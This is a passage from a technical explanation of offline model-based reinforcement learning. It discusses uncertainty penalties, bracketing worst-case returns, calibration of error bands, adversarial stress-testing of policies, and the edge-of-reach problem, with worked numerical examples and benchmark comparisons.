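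MOReL's implementation uses the largest disagreement between any two ensemble members to decide which state-action pairs are unknown. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the published code with the MOReL paper and found that the code has no absorbing HALT state. It also found that the halting penalty differed considerably from the paper's and that the reward function was hard-coded instead of learned.

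In 2020, MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 task-dataset combinations, compared with 5 for the best earlier method, and MOPO beat both greedy model-based training and the leading model-free methods of the time. Later methods overtook both. In the 2022 comparison by Guo and colleagues, MOReL scored far below both their method and the model-free EDAC, and in 2025 NEUBAY scored well on D4RL without pessimism. These results cannot be combined into a current ranking because they cover different selections of datasets and different amounts of tuning, but they show that a high score on these benchmarks no longer requires a penalty.

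Penalties are still used because they are easy to add to an existing method. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with the standard policy-training algorithm PPO to train real robots from recorded data.

### When a bonus or penalty is enough

For finite tables, a well-designed penalty is as good as any method can be in terms of data. He describes VI-LCB, which runs ordinary value iteration and subtracts a penalty from each pair's value. In its refined form, the main part of the penalty is proportional to

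$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V(s'))}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of observations. It is large only if the possible next states differ in value, which removes much of the looseness described above. With estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for next states worth 10, 5 and 0, the standard deviation is 3.9, so 100 observations give 0.39 before constants. If all three states are worth the same, this part is zero. The amount of data that VI-LCB needs matches the theoretical minimum up to constants and logarithmic factors.

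For exploration with many state coordinates, the evidence also favours a bonus, since SOMBRL beat H-UCRL in both direct comparisons and took less than half the time. Hallucinated inputs do have the advantage of directing the agent only to uncertainty that could lead to a reward. In the two-step example, the agent earns a reward only at 2.5 or beyond, and loses 0.2 for each unit of push. Suppose it has stood still for one episode and is now certain about standing still but not about pushing. With a bonus equal to the width of the band, a full push earns 0.3 and loses 0.2, so the agent starts to push. But a push to the left earns the same bonus as one to the right, although no plausible model predicts a reward on the left. H-UCRL would push only to the right. This advantage matters most when trials are expensive and the state has few enough coordinates for H-UCRL's planner to handle.

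On fixed data, the direct comparisons are less clear. RAMBO's adversary takes about a day to train, and its lead over MOReL's penalty shrank to about one point when its settings were chosen using only the training data. Guo and colleagues' method, which samples models, gained much more with one setting for all datasets. These systems also differ in ways other than using a penalty or a worst case, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is better.

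Modelling the worst case helps when the policy can act to reduce the effect of model errors. In the example with a target between 1.2 and 2, the uncertainty band is equally wide everywhere, so the penalty is the same for every policy. An agent that plans in the mean model with this penalty has no reason to aim for the middle of the target rather than the edge at 1.2, where any shortfall makes it miss. Increasing the penalty does not help, because it lowers the return of both plans equally. If the agent instead plans against a hallucinated adversary, it aims for 1.6 and uses the second step to correct the error from the first.

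A penalty also counts an error that two policies share against each of them separately. In the grip example, the revised policy beats the current one by 1 whatever the grip. Subtracting the full uncertainty leaves 0 for the current policy, 1 for the revised one and 2 for the cautious one, so the agent picks the cautious policy, which may do worse than the current one. ARMOR avoids this by evaluating both policies under the same model.

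## Checking whether the approximation can be trusted

A trained adversary, an ensemble or a penalty produces an estimate of the worst-case return, but usually no indication of how far that estimate is from the true minimum over the set of plausible models. Several tests can reduce this uncertainty. They are easiest to interpret after training, when the policy is fixed, because the minimum depends on the policy.

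### Bracketing the worst case

Let $W$ be the policy's lowest return over the plausible set of models. The policy's return under any model in the set is an upper bound on $W$, however the search found that model. An exactly solved relaxation, such as robust value iteration over a larger rectangular set, gives a lower bound.

Suppose policy A always returns 5, while policy B's return depends on an unknown steering offset $x$ between $-1$ and 1. B returns 6 at $x=-1$, 7 at the fitted value $x=0$, 7.3 at $x=0.3$ and 2 at $x=1$, and its return varies linearly between these points. An adversary that starts at the fitted value and follows the gradient towards lower returns moves left until it stops at $x=-1$. The worst case it finds is 6, so B looks safer than A. Restarting the search anywhere to the right of 0.3 finds B's true worst case, which is 2.

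A relaxation that lets the offset change at every step might give 1 for B and still 5 for A. Before the restart, B's bracket therefore runs from 1 to 6, so B's guarantee could be better or worse than A's, and the midpoint of 3.5 is not an estimate of it. After the restart, the bracket runs from 1 to 2, entirely below 5, so A has the better guarantee even though B's exact minimum remains unknown.

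A bracket can be wide because the search is weak or the relaxation is loose. More searching can only lower the upper end, and a tighter relaxation can only raise the lower end, so trying both shows where the gap comes from.

The upper end is valid only if the model found belongs to the plausible set. RAMBO and similar methods penalise poor fit rather than limit it, so one has to compute the trained model's likelihood and compare it with the tolerance. Simulation noise also biases the lowest estimated return downward. If episode returns have a standard deviation of 5, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.5, and the lowest of 20 such averages for models with the same expected return is about 0.9 too low on average. Simulating the selected model again with fresh random numbers removes this bias.

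A useful lower bound is harder to get. With continuous states, exact relaxations are practical only when the state has few dimensions. The penalised return from the previous section is also a lower bound if its error estimate is valid, but the penalty can cancel out most of the return.

For an optimistic plan, the errors are reversed, so the search gives the lower end of the bracket and the relaxation gives the upper. If a known route returns 7 and the bracket for a new one runs from 6 to 9, the bracket does not show whether the new route could be better, but trying the route would resolve this.

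Real episodes also test the bracket. If their average return is clearly below the lower end of a pessimistic bracket, or clearly above the upper end of an optimistic one, the true dynamics lie outside the set. If the average falls inside a pessimistic bracket, it shows only that the search missed the minimum.

### Testing the error bands

The bracket bounds the real return only if the model is calibrated. Held-out transitions can show that a model is miscalibrated, though no finite test can confirm calibration for every state and action. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, choose confidence levels $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and compute the fraction $\hat p_j$ of outcomes that fall below the predicted $p_j$ quantile. If the model is calibrated, plotting $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$ should give a diagonal line, and the sum of $(p_j-\hat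 p_j)^2$ measures how far the plot departs from it.

A random sample of the log tests the model only where earlier policies went. If the new policy can safely run for a few episodes, its transitions are a better test, provided one computes the coverage before refitting the model. With 100 independent transitions, the observed coverage of a 90 per cent band has a standard error of three percentage points. Steps in the same episode tend to share errors, so several short episodes are more informative than one long one. Someone with only a log can hold out all the data from one of the policies that produced it.

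In a noisy environment, this test can miss a serious fault. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the model's epistemic standard deviation is 0.01 when it should be 0.3. The model's 90 per cent band for the next state still contains about 88 per cent of outcomes. Repeating the same action from the same state 100 times and averaging the outcomes would expose the error, but this is usually possible only in a simulator or laboratory.

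A calibrated forecast can also be useless. Suppose a car skids every time on an icy road and never on a dry one, and drives equally often on both. A model that predicts a 50 per cent chance of skidding everywhere is calibrated in the everyday sense, but cannot help the driver choose between the roads. A useful forecast must also be sharp, meaning its bands are as narrow as the data allow.

### Recalibration and its limits

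If the plot departs from the diagonal, one can correct the quantiles by fitting an increasing function that maps predicted frequencies to observed ones, as Kuleshov and colleagues did. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95 per cent quantile, the function relabels it as the 80 per cent quantile, and the corrected 95 per cent quantile is higher. On eight regression datasets, this correction reduced a neural network's average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.030. An ensemble of five networks without recalibration averaged 0.126, so training an ensemble was not enough to ensure calibration.

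*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds recalibration to the learning loop. After each round, the agent sets aside part of its data, fits the model to the rest and uses the reserved part to recalibrate it. In a test with sales data for 100 supermarket items, an agent ordered perishable stock to limit waste and shortages, and recalibration reduced their combined total from 20,506 to 16,793 units. On Half-Cheetah, recalibration let a planner with an ensemble match the previous best method using half as much data. These agents maximised average return, so the results do not show that recalibration makes a worst-case bound valid.

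Malik and colleagues also prove that, for finite tables, a model gives the correct value of a policy if it is calibrated on the states the policy visits in the long run. The value is an average over those states. In the skidding example, the model predicts the average number of skids correctly but is wrong about each road.

The correction is reliable only for new data that resemble the calibration data. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the data can make the forecasts worse, and a newly optimised policy causes such a shift. Relabelling quantiles also doesn't help when all ensemble members make the same wrong prediction, as in the trailer example, because their disagreement is zero and rescaling leaves it at zero.

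Malik and colleagues correct each state coordinate separately, because correcting them jointly is intractable in general. But the guarantees for worst-case planning need every coordinate to stay inside its band at every step. If the band for each of 17 coordinates has 99 per cent coverage and misses are independent, the chance of this over 20 steps is $0.99^{340}$, or about 3 per cent.

### From one step to many

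Error bands that are accurate for one step can be inaccurate over a long horizon, because errors at different steps may share a cause. Suppose a model predicts the positions of a fleet of robots, and its error per step has a standard deviation of 0.1. The 90 per cent band of $\pm0.16$ passes the one-step test. A planner that draws a new error at every step predicts that the position error will have a standard deviation of 1 after 100 steps, because independent errors partly cancel. But if each robot's error is the same at every step, perhaps because of its wheel size, the actual standard deviation is 10. The planner's 90 per cent band for step 100 then contains only 13 per cent of the robots.

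A hallucinated adversary avoids this problem because it can choose errors in the same direction at every step. If a robot's constant error lies inside the one-step band, its final position lies inside the adversary's range. Curi and colleagues therefore require calibration only for one-step predictions, but it must hold for all states and actions at once. For any other planner, one can replay recorded action sequences in the model and compare coverage after 1, 10 and 100 steps.

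### How well uncertainty measures find model errors

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested six uncertainty measures on models whose true errors were known from a simulator. One test applied each model to logs from policies outside its training data. For a harder test, the researchers trained policies without any penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each simulated state and action in the true simulator to measure the error in the model's predicted next state.

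The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. A value of 1 means the uncertainty measure ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means it is unrelated to them.

| Measure | Half-Cheetah, other logs | Half-Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
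| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble's variance, the sixth measure, did almost as well as its standard deviation. On Half-Cheetah, even the best measures were much less accurate for policies that exploited the model, where a penalty matters most. Testing only on other logs would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

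Rare large errors were hard to isolate. The ensemble's standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25 at flagging the largest 1 per cent of errors, so roughly three out of four alarms were false. Random flagging would score 0.01. The measures detected large errors better than they detected distance from the data, partly because the models sometimes predicted accurately far from it. Distance from the data therefore cannot replace measuring the error. All these environments were deterministic, so the results may not carry over to noisy ones.

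In a 2026 regression test, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the uncertainty of a ten-member ensemble collapsed in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding a fixed random function with a chosen smoothness to each network preserved the uncertainty there. The test used a small synthetic problem, not a dynamics model, but it shows that even ten networks can make similar predictions where they have no data to support them.

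### Attacking the policy again

To test the upper end of the bracket, one keeps the policy fixed, trains new adversaries from different starting points and for several times as long, and records the lowest return found so far. A sequence such as 6.0, 5.1, 4.9, 4.9 suggests that this value is levelling off. If it is still falling when the computing budget runs out, the claimed worst case is provisional. In the RH-UCRL experiments, two methods did well against the adversaries they had trained with but failed against new ones.

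Agreement between restarts is limited evidence that the search has found the minimum. If 30 independent restarts find nothing lower, one can be 95 per cent confident that another restart of the same kind has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a lower value. A different kind of search might still find one.

It is therefore worth trying a different adversary, such as random search, which still works where the gradient is zero. A simple check on a hallucinated adversary is to hold one coordinate of $\eta$ at 1 or $-1$ throughout and the others at 0. For Half-Cheetah's 17 coordinates this takes 34 evaluations, and if any of them gives a lower return than the trained adversary, training failed to find the worst case. An adversary can also choose among samples from an ensemble. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025)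 generate several candidate next states and continue from one ranked near the bottom.

The comparison is fair only if all the adversaries search the same set of models. An adversary that can choose any model inside the error band may find a lower return than one that changes a network's weights, simply because the band contains more models.

### Varying the band and the rollout length

Increasing $\beta$ widens the band and adds models to the set, so the true worst-case value of a fixed policy cannot rise. If the reported value rises by more than simulation noise, the inner search has failed.

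Varying $\beta$ also shows how much the guarantee depends on it. In the example with a target between 1.2 and 2, the policy that aims for 1.6 and corrects its first error always succeeds if the band extends 0.3 to either side, as assumed. The guarantee holds up to 0.4, a third more than assumed, and is lost beyond that. A user who doubts the calibration can compare this margin with the errors on held-out data.

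The length of a rollout, a simulated trajectory, can change the result just as much. The 2021 study *Revisiting Design Choices* found that errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily along a rollout. The simulation often recovered from these spikes, and longer rollouts mainly made them more likely. In tests on twelve D4RL datasets, 20-step rollouts with an automatically adjusted penalty and one setting for every dataset scored 49.0 on average. The study's own runs of MOPO, with rollouts of one or five steps and separate tuning for each dataset, averaged 34.2.

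Tuning the measure, penalty weight, ensemble size and rollout length separately for each dataset raised the average to 65.2. The best rollout lengths ranged from 5 to 47 steps. Cao and colleagues also found that the best ensemble size and rollout length for MOPO differed between Half-Cheetah and Hopper, and that a single model did much worse than an ensemble. A result at one rollout length is therefore weak evidence for a method, especially for a user who has only logged data and cannot tune in the real environment.

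### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits model errors | Predicted return far above the real one, or above anything in the log | Replay simulated actions in the real system and compare next states |
| The policy refuses to act | Actions near zero and a return equal to that of standing still | Reduce the pessimism or the action penalty, or add optimism if exploring |
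| The adversary never leaves the fitted model | Worst-case and average returns almost equal, with no change as $\beta$ grows | Push $\eta$ to the edge of the band by hand |
| The ensemble agrees falsely | Little disagreement where held-out errors are large | Remove one region's data, retrain, and check whether disagreement there rises |
| Rollouts are too short | Value estimates that keep growing beyond any possible return, while simulated rewards stay normal | Lengthen the rollouts, or use the lowest estimate from several value networks |

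Some of these signs can appear even when the approximation has not failed. Standing still may be the best worst-case policy, and a policy that corrects errors well may lose little under any plausible model. The follow-up tests help distinguish these cases from failures.

### When short rollouts are the problem

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining short rollouts with a learned value function can fail even if the dynamics model is perfect.

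Suppose the recorded positions lie between 0 and 10, each move covers at most 1, and rollouts last five steps. The agent can reach positions between 14 and 15 only on the last step, so it never acts from them. Training updates the value of a state when the agent acts there, and bases the update on the value of the next state. The values between 14 and 15 therefore influence other values, but nothing corrects them. If they start too high, the policy learns to move towards them and the error spreads. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

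To separate this problem from model error, they replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The uncertainty penalty is then zero, so all methods that use one become the same algorithm. On nine D4RL datasets, the average score of MOBILE, a leading penalty method, fell from 96.7 to 38.5. On one Hopper dataset it fell from 112.6 to 6.1.

An experiment on a small two-dimensional task confirmed the cause. With 10-step rollouts in a 30-step task, the agent failed even though its model was exact. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, solved the problem.

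Exploding values and model exploitation can look similar, but can be distinguished by checking the simulated rewards. On one Walker2D dataset, rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ for model exploitation to explain the values, but they stayed below 10. With rewards below 10 and $\gamma=0.99$, no correct value can exceed 1,000, so a program can automatically flag any value above that.

Sims and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVL, which trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate, because the networks disagree most at edge-of-reach states. RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true one. Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on model uncertainty, which correlate with this disagreement, had worked on D4RL mainly by suppressing edge-of-reach values. A high D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty detects model errors. They also note that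 dynamics models for these benchmarks are very accurate. With less accurate models, an agent may need protection against both model errors and the edge-of-reach problem, and how to balance the two is still an open question.
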